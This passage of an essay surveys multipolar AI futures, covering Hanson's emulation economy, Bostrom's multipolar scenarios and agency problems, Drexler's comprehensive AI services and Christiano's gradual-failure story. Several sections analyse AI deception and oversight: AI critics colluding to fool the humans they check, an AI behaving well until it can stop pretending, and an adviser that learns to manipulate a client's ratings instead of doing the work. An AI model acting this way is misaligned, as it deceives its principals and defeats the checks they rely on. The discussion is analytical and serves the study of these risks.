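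His best objection is that copies adapted to different jobs may have no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind, so a clan that keeps resetting everyone to a single version gives up much of that specialised skill. The loss would be small for a surgeon who performs five unrelated operations a day but ruinous for an engineer ten years into designing a reactor, so her clan would have to let her keep changing and accept the risk that she would come to disagree with it. Overcoming Bias adds that em societies might be wary of clans that cooperate too closely, much as firms and nations today suffer when family loyalty overrides everything else.

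The number of agents in a clan therefore depends on how long its copies run before someone resets them. A million copies that return to the same state every evening share one set of values, even though they run on separate machines. If they instead lived apart for twenty subjective years, they would become a million separate agents, as alike as relatives. Shulman's global singleton requires clans of frequently reset copies to be competitive in almost every kind of work, and he gives no strong reason to think they would be.

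### Workers who give orders

An em worker takes orders and can also give them. Suppose a human client hires an em lawyer to draft a contract. She hands parts of the job to four other ems, making three temporary copies of herself to look up precedents and paying an em accountant from another clan to check the tax clause.

The grid in ARCHES has human stakeholders on one side and AI systems on the other, and this arrangement fits it poorly whether ems count as people or as AI systems. If ems are people, the client has hired a professional, and the only AI involved is whatever ordinary software the ems use. If ems are AI systems, one stakeholder is relying on five systems, one of which directs the other four, and the grid does not record delegation from one machine to another. Critch and Krueger set aside whether emulations are human because they suspected that the answer would make little difference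 to most current research on human survival, but it makes a large difference to any count of stakeholders.

Hanson's growth model works the same way whether each machine is an independent worker repaying its debts or property whose owner collects its earnings, and wages fall in both cases. The political consequences differ, however. If every copy had a vote, a clan could win an election by buying enough hardware to run more copies just before it. Hanson noted in 1994 that "one man, one vote" would need substantial changes.

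Biological humans are also hard to classify. Hanson calls them marginal in the em era, and Caplan objected that people who owned most of the economy's assets would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". In the comments below the Econlib review, Hanson asked readers to consider how much control stockholders have over public companies today. A retired shareholder who collects dividends and gives no instructions is not delegating anything to an AI system. So the em economy could contain billions of very rich humans, only a few of whom were stakeholders in ARCHES's sense.

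### Would emulations come first?

Hanson expected emulations before other kinds of AI because progress in AI looked slow. In a talk about the book, he said that researchers with twenty years in the field typically told him it had moved 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human abilities in that time, with no acceleration. At that pace, going the whole way would take two to four centuries, while he thought emulation might need only about one.

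Alexander pointed out in his Slate Star Codex review that surveys of hundreds of AI researchers gave much earlier dates, generally under fifty years, and that Hanson had apparently not asked a single neuroscientist about emulation. He added that engineers usually build a working machine long before they can copy the living version. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew without flapping its wings, for example, and power stations produce energy without digesting their fuel.

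In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that he had more expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change than on how likely that was. This is a fair defence of the book, but it leaves readers to judge the probability themselves, and the evidence since 2016 has favoured Alexander's view. AI that copies no particular brain already does paid work such as programming, while nobody has emulated a human brain. In 2024 a scientific consortium published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what Hanson's method requires, including each cell's state and how it changes.

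Much of the economics also applies to AI that is not copied from human brains. The growth model needs only machines that can do people's jobs, and at an Oxford seminar in January 2010, Shulman presented the superorganism argument as applying to any intelligent software that can be copied cheaply. Hanson's detailed picture of em society does not carry over, because he assumed that ems would behave like the people they came from.

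### Would competition stay lawful?

Caplan also asked why employers would not torture ems into working harder. Hanson's book says that pain is rarely used to motivate workers in advanced jobs today, so it is probably not very useful. Caplan answered that it is rare because free workers can quit. He gave the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and were motivated well enough by fear of execution.

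Hanson's wage mechanism gives him a better argument. When a free em already works for little more than the cost of its hardware, an owner saves almost nothing by enslaving it. The owner would gain only if fear made the em work better, as Caplan suspects it would. Hanson took the danger of enslavement seriously where no law prevented it. In 1994 he imagined pirates stealing one copy of an upload and running millions more as tortured slaves in hidden places, and he expected uploads to be paranoid about security.

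Alexander worried that employers able to edit ems might give them a permanent dose of stimulants, or take control of the part of the brain that feels reward, until they neither had nor wanted any thought except the task in front of them. Hanson replied that such workers would be less productive than they look, because people who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind finds problems that a focused one misses, and getting on with colleagues is part of most jobs. He added that Alexander, a psychiatrist who also wrote long essays, was just the sort of person an em economy would want to copy more or less as he was. This reply is persuasive about the first generation of ems but less so about later ones, after employers have had thousands of subjective years to find out which parts of a mind they can do without.

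### Would ordinary humans keep their property?

Hanson's case for human prosperity depends on people owning assets, because they could no longer earn a living by working. In 1994 he advised readers to buy shares in mutual funds and look for ways to sell part of their future wages. Governments could tax uploads and compensate the losers, though he noted that, measured per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

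Hanson gave two reasons why ems might leave human wealth alone. First, a revolt is hard to contain. Short people know that if they killed all the tall people tonight, blond people might be next. Second, ems would rely on the same courts and banks as humans, and retired ems would be as slow and vulnerable as humans. He therefore advised against banishing ems to space or treating them as property, since violence is more common between groups that live apart.

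Caplan attacked this with arithmetic. In one calendar year, ems would live through thousands of subjective years, or about a hundred generations. If each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance of its happening within the year would be:

1 − 0.995^100 = 39 per cent

Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope", which is different from telling people not to worry. He added that he could say little about what would happen after the em era's year or two. In a second post on Econlib (2016), Caplan said this missed the point because his figure applied to the first year.

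The calculation is right, but the result depends heavily on the starting number. At 0.05 per cent per generation, the chance in a year is about 5 per cent, and nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth. The calculation also assumes that each generation decides independently. If clans reset their members to a saved state, there would be no new generations in that sense, and the original person's attitude to other people's property could persist for thousands of subjective years. Caplan did not expect the disaster, because he thought investors would copy the humblest and most docile workers they could find. In his view, this undermined most of what Hanson had written about how ems would live.

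## Bostrom's multipolar scenarios of 2014

Chapter 11 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) starts from Hanson's model of an economy of copied minds. Most of the book concerns a single AI that gains a decisive strategic advantage. In this chapter Bostrom asks what would happen if several superintelligent agencies were still competing after the takeoff, which he calls a multipolar outcome.

Bostrom considers multipolar scenarios partly because a world with many AIs might arrive, and partly because people might hope that rival AIs would keep one another in check. He compares an AI constrained by rivals to a charitable foundation set up by a billionaire. Even if the foundation ignores her wishes, it has to obey the law and treat its staff decently. But if a random word generator had chosen its mission, the foundation could obey the law and still waste her fortune. In the same way, rival AIs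 might stop one another from seizing the world and still spend their shares of it on things that no human wants.

### Horses and human workers

Bostrom thought human labour could follow the same course as the labour of horses. Ploughs and carriages at first made horses more productive, but tractors and cars later replaced the horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, and many had been slaughtered. Bostrom reasoned that once machines did nearly every job better and more cheaply than people, wages would fall to the machines' running cost, as in Hanson's model.

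The number of horses later recovered to nearly 10 million, because richer Americans could afford to ride for pleasure. People might likewise keep some jobs, such as athlete or musician, if customers preferred a human. Bostrom was unsure how common that preference would be. He pointed out that nobody had yet built a cheap mechanical horse that eats hay and looks, smells and behaves like a real one. If someone did, demand for real horses would probably fall again.

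The economist Tyler Cowen was more optimistic. *Superintelligence 17*, a later instalment of the online reading guide to the book, quotes his prediction that smart machines will always complement people. He expected those who work well with machines to become extremely wealthy and employ many others as personal servants. He appealed to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

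Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage, though. If a machine can do a day's human work for fifty cents of electricity, no employer will pay a person more than that. Cowen's servants would earn a decent living only if their employers wanted human company or service for its own sake.

Unlike horses, people own capital. Bostrom put capital owners' share of world income at about 30 per cent and workers' share at about 70 per cent. If AI counts as capital and does all the work, the owners' share approaches 100 per cent. If total income also grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the owners' income rises from 30 to nearly 1,000, while people who have only their wages are left with almost nothing.

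Many people have only their wages. In Denmark and Sweden, about 30 per cent of the population reported debts larger than their assets. Bostrom thought pensions, charity and taxes could still make everyone comfortable, because there would be much more wealth to share. A single country might be able to support every human being while spending proportionally no more than many countries now spend on foreign aid.

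Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, was less confident that owning shares would help. Index funds don't cover the whole economy, and new firms in fast-growing fields often need so little outside money that ordinary savers can't buy into them. People could therefore keep all their shares and still miss most of the growth. Savers also have no say in what the firms do.

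### A return to subsistence

For most of history, when people had more food they raised more children, until the average income fell back to subsistence. The economy has grown faster than the population only since the Industrial Revolution. Bostrom regarded the low birth rates of rich countries as temporary, because groups that want large families, such as the Hutterites, would make up a growing share of later generations. That could take a long time among humans, but a population of digital minds could double in minutes and soon fill all the available hardware.

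One reader of *Superintelligence 17* suggested that people could stay ahead of the problem by spreading through space. Another replied that the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a population can keep doubling. Between years 100 and 200 of expansion, for example, the volume would grow eightfold, while a population that doubled every ten years would grow about a thousandfold.

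Private property might offer some protection. Bostrom imagined clans that follow different policies:

- Some spend everything they own and end up poor.
- Some have as many offspring as they can, so their property grows but each member lives near subsistence.
- Some let their numbers grow more slowly than their capital, so each member gets richer.

If a government kept taxing the careful clans to support the others as they grew, everyone would end up near subsistence. Taxing the rich to support jobless people is therefore affordable only as long as the number of claimants stays limited, which requires somebody to limit copying once claimants can copy themselves.

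Bostrom pictured people living on tiny investment incomes and taking drugs to slow their metabolism because they could afford little food. They might end up as barely conscious brains in vats, saving up to pay for a clone. *Superintelligence 18*, from the same reading group, considers this unlikely, since people with some capital should do well unless they lose it to theft or trickery or have very many children. Theft seems a more pressing danger than having too many children, because biological humans can't multiply as fast as software.

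Machines might also invest more skilfully than people, so the machines' share of the economy could approach 100 per cent even without theft. Human wealth could still grow in absolute terms. If people had AI that reliably served their interests, it could manage their savings and earn them the same return as the machines.

### What competition might remove

Once most workers are digital, their welfare may matter more than that of the humans who own them. Bostrom doubted that legal freedom would help them much. If a law set wages above subsistence, investors could create workers who chose to hand the extra money back.

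The workers might still be happy. In worldwide surveys, people rate their happiness at about 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, which might suggest that moderate happiness is useful. But an employer could adjust a digital worker's mood directly and would choose whichever mood produced the most work. The economy could be close to paradise if eager workers were the most productive, or horrible if anxious workers were. Bostrom claimed only that nobody knew which kind of worker would be more productive.

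He also feared that the emulated workers might stop feeling anything. An emulation might hand its arithmetic to a cheaper specialised program, then its conversation, and finally its decisions. Emulations that insisted on doing their own thinking would gradually lose ground to those that didn't. The economy might end up as what Bostrom called a "Disneyland without children", containing structures far more complex than any human mind but nobody to enjoy what it produced.

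This argument assumes that a humanlike mind is an inefficient way to organise mental work. Competition might preserve whole minds if a mathematics program were useful only when closely fitted to particular programs for language and decisions. The replacements might also be conscious. Bostrom considered both possibilities and saw no compelling reason to be confident that humanlike minds would survive.

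Bostrom described the same danger ten years earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one scenario, minds outsource their functions until no conscious being is left. In another, work crowds out everything enjoyable. He argued that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent these outcomes.

Even a very small disadvantage from a trait can matter over time. Suppose two lineages start at the same size. One spends some of its income on music and grows by 10 per cent a period. The other spends nothing on music and grows by 11 per cent. Each period, the musical lineage's size relative to its rival is multiplied by 1.10/1.11, or about 0.991. After about 77 periods it is half the size of its rival, and after 500 it is about one ninetieth.

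But after those 77 periods, the musical lineage is still about 1,500 times larger than when it started. It begins to shrink only when the total population can no longer grow. Suppose the hardware can run only 1,000 minds, starting with 500 from each lineage, and the rival keeps the same relative advantage. After 77 periods there are about 333 musical minds, and after 500 there are about 11. Selection therefore threatens music most in the crowded, subsistence-level world that Bostrom expected.

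Music might survive among digital minds if it were useful for showing off, as a peacock's tail is. Bostrom was sceptical, because digital minds needn't court mates and could prove their abilities by letting an auditor inspect their code. One reader of *Superintelligence 17* asked why suitors don't already show audited certificates of their wealth and fitness. Another answered that the first man to try it would look odd. Habits of display can evidently persist after an easier substitute becomes available, though perhaps not for long where each copy of a digital mind has to earn enough to keep running.

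Evolution's past record also offers little reassurance. It has produced conscious minds on Earth, but Bostrom noted that we would observe this even if life had died out early on nearly every other planet, because observers exist only on the planets where it survived.

### How one power could still emerge

Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks many AIs could settle into a fairly stable mix of competition and cooperation. Bostrom thought such a world might not last, and described several ways it could turn into a singleton.

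One possibility is a second technological leap. If the first superintelligences were emulations, for example, they might later invent a much more powerful, self-improving AI. Suppose two projects complete the first transition three days apart, and research afterwards runs a thousand times faster than before. The leader's three-day head start then equals about eight years of research at the old speed. But if spying and copying have sped up just as much, the second project can also catch up a thousand times faster, so the leap has to be sudden even by the standards of that faster world.

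The leader might also be more willing to use its advantage than a human government would be. It could have superintelligent advice about whether an attack would succeed. If its population were digital, it would have less to fear from a counterattack, since it could replace its losses as Shulman's superorganisms could.

Bostrom's second route starts from those superorganisms. He argued that their members needn't be copies of one person, as long as they are all committed to the same goal. Large human organisations lose a great deal to supervision and office politics. A firm or state whose AIs all shared its goals would avoid these losses and could grow much larger.

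A law meant to protect emulations could make this more likely. If firms couldn't delete workers without their consent, a firm with self-interested workers would have to pay for their hardware forever, even after it had no use for them. Members of a superorganism would delete themselves voluntarily, so the law would give superorganisms an advantage.

Lower internal costs explain why organisations might grow, but not why only one would remain. Two equally powerful states with equally loyal members could stay rivals indefinitely. One would still need a decisive lead or an agreement to absorb the other.

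### Cheating and bargaining

Bostrom's third route is a treaty. Rival powers could agree to stop arms races, share out the resources of space and develop new AI slowly enough to test it. But each party may suspect the others of cheating.

When two nuclear powers agree to disarm, verifying the agreement costs money, and inspectors may steal secrets or fail to find a hidden weapons programme. AI could improve inspection, but it could also make concealment easier, because digital minds could design a weapon while leaving few physical traces.

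A reliable lie detector would help, but a leader could still cheat. She could order her subordinates to build the weapon in secret and hide it even from her, then erase her own memory of the order. When inspectors questioned her, she would truthfully deny knowing about the weapon. States could guard against this by regularly testing their officials for an intention to cheat, but only if the tests began before anyone had set up such a scheme.

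Detecting cheating is sometimes enough, because the injured party can respond by leaving the treaty. If cheating would give a state such an advantage that it no longer cared how others responded, someone would need the power to stop it by force. Bostrom suggested an independent agency stronger than any signatory, and the signatories would jointly supervise the design of its AI's motives. Such an agency would be a singleton, but Bostrom allowed for a singleton whose inhabitants decide its goals, so the signatories could control it and remain separate in most other respects.

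The signatories also have to agree on how to divide the benefits. If two people can earn a dollar together and each insists on sixty cents, they earn nothing. AI might make this problem harder, because some machines might be able to make unbreakable commitments and prove that they have made them. The first to commit could commit to refusing any deal that gave it less than 99 cents, leaving the other to choose between one cent and nothing.

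The other side could prevent this by committing in advance to reject unfair offers. If both sides committed to incompatible demands, negotiations would fail and might lead to war. Bostrom hoped an obvious principle of fairness would help them agree, but he did not claim to know the outcome.

Bostrom saw no clear reason why a treaty should take long if the parties were ever going to reach one. That seems too optimistic, since each side might gain by holding out until the other gave way. The agency enforcing the treaty would also need AI whose motives its designers can reliably choose. Bostrom expected superintelligent negotiators to be better than humans at building such AI, but a treaty would still depend on someone solving the control problem, which is the subject of most of his book.

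### The sponsor, the developers and their AI

In chapter 9 Bostrom divides that problem into two agency problems. An agency problem arises when an agent's interests may differ from its principal's.

| | First agency problem | Second agency problem |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The project's sponsor | The project |
| Agent | The human developers | The AI they build |
| When it mainly occurs | During development | Once the AI is operating |
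| Remedies | Background checks, audits and other ordinary management | New methods |

Even for the first problem, ordinary management checks slow a project down, so a sponsor in a close race may skip them. The second problem is harder, because testing an AI before release might not reveal its aims. A sufficiently clever AI could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

Either problem can occur without the other. Suppose a health ministry commissions an AI to distribute vaccines. If the engineers secretly make it favour their home town and it does as they intended, the ministry has the first problem but not the second. If the engineers are honest but the AI learns to maximise the number of vaccinations recorded on paper, the ministry has only the second problem.

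Hanson later questioned how far such problems support predictions of catastrophe. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to a scenario by Christiano, he wrote that economists had found many things that make agents hard to manage, such as hidden actions and unreliable information about results, but he knew of nothing in their work to suggest that more capable agents would leave their principals catastrophically worse off. Bostrom's answer to the general point would be that fines and dismissal can't restrain an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. Hanson's objection is stronger in a multipolar world, where no AI has that advantage.

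Bostrom's pair of principal-agent problems is an early account of delegation with two layers. ARCHES does not treat the first layer, between sponsor and developers, separately. In its taxonomy, that layer affects only whether the sponsor and the developers count as one stakeholder or several.

Each layer in Bostrom's account has one principal. The sponsor can be anyone from one person to all of humanity, but he doesn't discuss at this point what the developers should do if the sponsor's members disagree. CEV was one attempt to answer that question. The second layer has one project and one system, so it leaves out the possibility that two AIs, each faithful to its own project, could harm everyone by fighting.

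Ten projects would have ten versions of each agency problem, plus the new problem of how the ten AIs treat one another. Bostrom therefore ended chapter 11 by rejecting the hope that competition would solve the control problem. He thought competition might only leave that problem unsolved and add new ones.

### AIs, owners or top-level powers

Changing one number at a time shows which number each conclusion depends on.

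| Conclusion | Many AI systems? | Many owners? | No single top-level power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace most human workers | Yes, or one system that can do many jobs at once | No | No |
| Competition cuts wages to the machines' running cost | Yes | Yes | No |
| Owners of capital receive nearly all income | No | No | No |
| Digital minds multiply until they live at subsistence | Yes | No | No, but a single power could prevent it |
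| Selection removes music or consciousness | Yes, in competing lineages | No | Yes, or a single power that does not intervene |
| A treaty creates a singleton | No | No | Yes, at the start |
| An AI betrays its own project | No | No | No |

A single company that owned every machine could still replace human workers, but it could keep the price of machine labour above the cost of running the machines. If there were several owners, each would have a reason to undercut the others. Like Hanson's shareholders, these owners need not be stakeholders in the ARCHES sense.

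A world government could leave millions of AIs and owners in place and still limit copying or tax AI lineages that had given up music. A national government could do the same within its borders, but it might then fall behind countries without such rules. Bostrom's argument depends most at this point on there being no top-level power.

A singleton makes a remedy possible, but not necessarily likely. Bostrom wrote that in singleton scenarios the outcome depends almost entirely on the singleton's values. A singleton that valued only paperclips would have as little use for music as the most ruthless lineage in a competitive economy.

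## Drexler's comprehensive AI services: general intelligence without a single agent

The superintelligences in Bostrom's book, whether one or many, were mostly agents, systems that pursue goals in the world over time and choose their own steps. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubted that very capable AI had to take this form. He shared his arguments in a series of online documents between December 2016 and November 2018, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published them as a technical report in January 2019.

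Drexler called his alternative comprehensive AI services (CAIS). In this model, a large collection of AI services together provides general intelligence, as long as the services can build new ones. Some of the services may be agents, but no single agent has to do everything. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a workshop that month, Drexler (2019) wrote that the "C" in CAIS serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence). Shah summarized the report in *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence* and took its core idea to be a focus on the path by which people will develop general intelligence.

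### Services that build services

Sotala (2020), quoting a summary of the report, defines a service as an AI system that produces a limited result for a particular task, with limited resources and in a limited time. Translation is the standard example. A translation system might draw on more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any human has, because all of it helps with difficult texts. But its job ends when the text is translated, so gathering money or computers for the future would waste effort.

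Drexler also separates learning from doing. People learn as they work, but AI developers usually train a system, test it and release a version that stays fixed until the next one. If a thousand self-driving cars each drive for an hour, the developer can train the next version on a thousand hours of experience and install it in every car, so no car has to improve itself.

He applies the same approach to AI research, in three steps:

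1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore let people automate and speed up all of AI research.

Drexler takes as a hypothesis that AI services can automate the work of developing AI, and if they can, development speeds up. Suppose a new AI system takes 100 hours of human work, with 50 spent on code, 30 on testing and 20 on finding ideas. If services take over the code and testing, the same staff can produce five times as many systems. If better services then cut the search for ideas to 2 hours, the staff can produce fifty times as many. This acceleration happens across many tools, none of which changes its own code, whereas Yudkowsky expected a similar acceleration inside one AI that rewrote itself.

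Drexler argued that human supervision need not slow this research much. People delay it if they take part in every step, but they can set its aims or watch for danger while it continues. He thought basic research needed little supervision because its products, such as better training methods, do not act on the world directly, whereas applications do and need much more supervision.

Drexler accepted that a group with fast-improving private tools might still pull far ahead of other developers, as in the one-project takeoff argument. That group would then own many services, and everyone else would have weaker ones.

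### Designing and running a factory

Drexler works through engineering design as an example of a task that seems to need an agent, since the designer has to understand the world, make plans and talk to people. A factory that makes refrigerators for vaccines could use the same arrangement:

1. The owners explain what they want, for example 10,000 refrigerators a month, a fixed budget and no deliveries at night. A conversation service asks questions and writes a description.
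2. Another service turns the description into technical specifications, such as floor area, power supply and tolerances.
3. Design services propose layouts, simulate them and score the results.
4. Other services look for faults. One of them, trained to predict what people will object to, points out that the lorries would pass a school.
5. The owners compare the remaining designs and choose one.
6. Once builders have finished the factory, separate services control the machines, order parts and schedule repairs.
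7. A monitoring service collects records of breakdowns, and a development service uses them to build and test an improved version of the control software.

A single AI running the factory would have to do all these jobs too. As Drexler puts it, "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." With separate services, the owners can test or replace the repair scheduler without changing the others.

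The services in step 3 could still mislead the owners, depending on how their developers score them. For example, suppose a layout would be worth 10 to the owners if they built it, and they have a 50 per cent chance of accepting an honest description and a 90 per cent chance of accepting an exaggerated one. If the developers score the service by the actual outcome, an honest description scores 5 on average and an exaggerated one scores 9. If they score it by what the layout would be worth once accepted, both descriptions score 10, so the service gains nothing by exaggerating. Drexler recommends the second method, but he warns that competition for customers may favour services whose advice is merely appealing.

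Drexler expected competition to push people into giving machines control of fast decisions, such as closing a valve before a tank bursts. But people can keep control of slow, important decisions. An AI that can make an excellent choice about whether to build a second factory can also offer the owners several excellent options, and they can take a week to consider them.

### Can many systems be kept from colluding?

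This arrangement relies on AI services checking one another. A common objection is that superintelligent checkers would collude with the systems they were supposed to check to deceive humans. Drexler replied that such collusion would be fragile. He had discussed the idea with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990, and Minsky encouraged him to write it up, but he put it off for more than 25 years.

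Drexler's argument concerns systems that answer questions, any of which may be untrustworthy. He assumes that the designers control what information each system receives. The argument rests on five conditions, each of which can fail.

| Condition | How it makes collusion harder | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse systems | Systems with different abilities and roles have fewer aims in common | The systems are copies of one model with different instructions |
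| Separate training | Systems with different histories are less likely to share a hidden aim or a code | They learned from the same data or from one another's output |
| Limited information | A system that answers once, without memory, cannot tell who else is involved or what they will do | The systems run for months, remember past dealings and exchange messages |
| Competition | A system gains by beating a rival's proposal or exposing its faults | The developers reward the whole group whenever the client accepts a plan |
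| Mutual checking | A single honest critic can reveal the plot | The client cannot tell which critic is right |

Suppose that ten critics examine a dangerous factory plan and that each has a 30 per cent chance of joining in a deception. If their choices are independent, the chance that all ten join is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. If they are ten copies of one model that always choose alike, the chance is 30 per cent, and adding more copies would not lower it.

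Checking also produces false alarms. If each of ten honest, independent critics wrongly objects to 5 per cent of good plans, about 40 per cent of good plans will attract at least one objection. People then have to decide which objections are sound, and some may concern engineering they don't understand. They can ask further AI services for help, but that only works if those services are independent too.

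Drexler also considers superintelligences capable enough to infer that others like themselves exist and to agree on a plan without communicating. He answers that they would also infer that unlike systems exist, including critics with opposing aims, and would see that deception is risky. This answer is reasonable if the critics really are different, a condition the rest of his argument also depends on.

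Services can also cause harm without colluding. One firm's ordering service might buy parts whenever the price falls, while another firm's pricing service cuts the price whenever orders fall. The developers may not have foreseen the result. Drexler expected such "unintended, perverse interactions" to be routine and thought researchers would learn from them. He also warned that groups of services might come to behave like an agent, because there is "no bright line" between agents and other systems.

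### Who directs the services?

Having many capable systems makes a takeover by one of them harder. Bostrom used "superpower" for an ability, such as hacking, in which one agent far exceeds everyone else combined, so no two agents can have the same superpower at once. Drexler distinguishes this from a "supercapability", which only has to be enormous by today's standards. An AI that could break into any present-day computer would have a supercapability, but it would have a superpower only if nobody had used similar AI to strengthen the computers first.

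Drexler imagines people preparing before dangerous agents exist. Superintelligent services would play out attacks and defences against each other, with the defenders given far more resources, and people would then install the defences that had worked. Surveillance would establish the most that any untrusted group could be building, and security forces would step in if that became dangerous. This would not require anyone to know how to give a superintelligent agent the right goals.

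Someone would have to run the surveillance and the security forces. If one organisation did so for the whole world, it would be close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense. If rival states each built their own, they might mistake one another's defences for preparations to attack, although Drexler hoped that AI could design systems useful only for defence. He left open how "the perceived interests and options of powerful, risk-averse actors might align".

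Drexler mostly presents the people who direct AI as parties who may come into conflict. In the report's preface, he writes that his work highlights "questions of what humans might choose to do with their capabilities". He later warns that services could "further empower bad actors" and that "one person's service may be another person's threat". He expects senior leaders to keep control of important decisions "unless forcibly dislodged", perhaps by more powerful people.

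He says much less about several people trying to direct the same services. He rejects the plan of having one agent optimise the world, partly because it seems "impossible to define human values in a way that would be generally accepted". His alternative is to give people options and discard any option that is worse in some respect and better in none. Suppose the factory's owners receive these three designs:

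| Design | Cost | Expected injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | 2 |
| B | $12 million | 1 |
| C | $13 million | 2 |

The services can discard C, because A is cheaper and equally safe. If one owner prefers A and another prefers B, the services can't settle the disagreement, and the owners need a vote, a contract or a court. If the owners agree on one set of instructions, the factory is an example of what ARCHES later called single/multi delegation, in which one stakeholder delegates to many AI systems. Critch and Krueger knew Drexler's ideas before they wrote ARCHES, since his acknowledgements thank them both, but this does not show that their categories came from him.

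### The case for a single agent

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen had already argued that AI used only as a tool would lose out to AI that acts. An agent can choose which data to learn from and which calculations to run, and it does not have to wait for a person to approve each step. The owners of a tool therefore have a reason to turn it into an agent. The argument is strongest where approval takes longer than the work. An owner who approves one factory design a year loses little time, but a trader who had to approve ten thousand purchases a day would soon stop reading them.

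In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) accepted that services might replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AI. He doubted that services could be both safe and competitive, because weak services are hard to combine into something that matches a unified agent, and powerful ones are hard to make safe individually. In the factory, a narrow ordering service might buy a year's supply of compressors just before the design service switched to another type. A service that understood the whole business would avoid this mistake, but it would be a powerful planner and much harder to test.

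Drexler would answer that coordination can be a service too, and that broad knowledge doesn't require broad goals, as translation shows. People also run factories by dividing the work among specialists. This is a good answer to the claim that separate services could not run a factory at all, but it does not settle whether they would be cheaper or faster than a single agent, and the outcome of competition might depend on that.

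A later critic argued that services are a poor substitute for an AI that could earn money with little or no supervision, which someone who wants to get rich would value. Earning money has no natural end or limit on resources, so it falls outside the definition of a service. The owner could divide it into limited tasks, such as raising this quarter's profit within a set budget, and review the results before assigning the next one. But an owner who skipped the reviews might move faster. Drexler had already conceded much of this in 2019, when he wrote that people might well build "money-maximizers" and that these presented particularly difficult problems.

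Military competition could create a similar demand. If one country automates more of its command than its opponent, it may be able to react before the opponent has finished deciding, which pushes the opponent to automate more as well. One reply was that an army would refuse a system that kept modifying itself, since the version it tested would not be the version it used. But an army could reject self-modification and still give command to a fixed agent that had passed its tests.

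### Language models and networks of agents

Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, after language models such as GPT-4 had appeared. He thought its general picture fitted the way people were using AI. But he had imagined specialised systems for specialised jobs, and was surprised that one language model could translate, write programs and answer medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt one model to many roles with further training or written instructions.

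This weakened his claim that a single general system would be needlessly complicated to build. He wrote that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably develop them even though services had made them less valuable. He also worried that a language model with no goals of its own could use its ability to imitate people to play the part of a dangerous agent. But he found it reassuring that models had learned so much about the world from text and images, because this reduced the need to train them by letting them act freely in realistic environments.

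By 2026 developers commonly run a general model as many agents at once. One copy may plan software while others write it and another reviews it. This division of roles resembles Drexler's services, with a proposer, several workers and a critic. But if every role uses the same model, the critic shares its training with the systems it is checking. Many agents also keep records of earlier work and send one another messages, whereas the argument that collusion could be avoided relied on systems that answer once and forget. Developers could restore some independence by using a critic from another company, hiding the workers' messages from it and starting it fresh for each review.

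A group of agents could also have general ability even if no member does. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this possibility "patchwork AGI". Suppose one agent can find company accounts but cannot read tables, another can read tables but cannot do statistics, and a third can do statistics but cannot search. Together they can produce a financial analysis that none could produce alone. Safety tests on each agent separately would miss what the group can do. The group might also form through ordinary trade between agents with different owners, without anyone deciding to build it.

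The proposed remedy is to confine such agents to controlled markets, which may be wholly or partly closed off from the human economy. These markets would have transaction rules, records that auditors can inspect, and reputations that follow each agent. Reputation gives critics a reason to be accurate, because clients will avoid those that have given bad reports. But it also requires agents to keep their identities and remember one another, which Drexler thought would make collusion easier. Unlike critics that answer once and forget, critics that expect to meet again can trade favours by overlooking each other's mistakes.

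## The gradual-failure stories of 2019: many people handing control to many machines

Drexler hoped that people could keep control of important decisions while AI services did most of the work. In March 2019, two months after Drexler's report appeared, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described in his essay *What failure looks like* how people in a world full of useful AI might lose control anyway. He thought things would probably go wrong more slowly than in the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which one malicious machine surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. His story has two parts, one ending in a "whimper" and the other in a "bang".

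### Getting what we measure

Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps the ones that score well. This suits goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test thousands of messages to find one that persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but the same method can't help Bob decide whether electing Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because the results take years to appear and nobody knows how to score them.

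Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of goal. Most of his examples come from institutions that already rely on imperfect measures.

| Who relies on AI | What people want | What the AI learns to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Products worth buying | Raise profits by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft |
| Investors | To use their wealth to change the world | Convince investors that they have changed it |
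| Police | Less crime | Reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding failures |
| Legislators | Solutions to real problems | Stop voters from noticing the problems |

Christiano gives the investor only two sentences, but her case can illustrate his whole argument. Suppose she spends $10 million of her profits each year cleaning up a polluted river. An AI adviser manages the work. Its developers trained it to earn high satisfaction ratings from clients.

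At first, each million spent on cleaning raises the investor's rating by 3 points, and each million spent on persuading her, through films, glossy reports and flattering phone calls, raises it by 2. The adviser spends its whole budget of ten million on cleaning and earns 30 points. Its developers then make it more persuasive, until each million spent on persuasion raises the rating by 4. The adviser moves the whole budget to persuasion and earns 40 points, so the investor is happier than before even though the cleaning has stopped.

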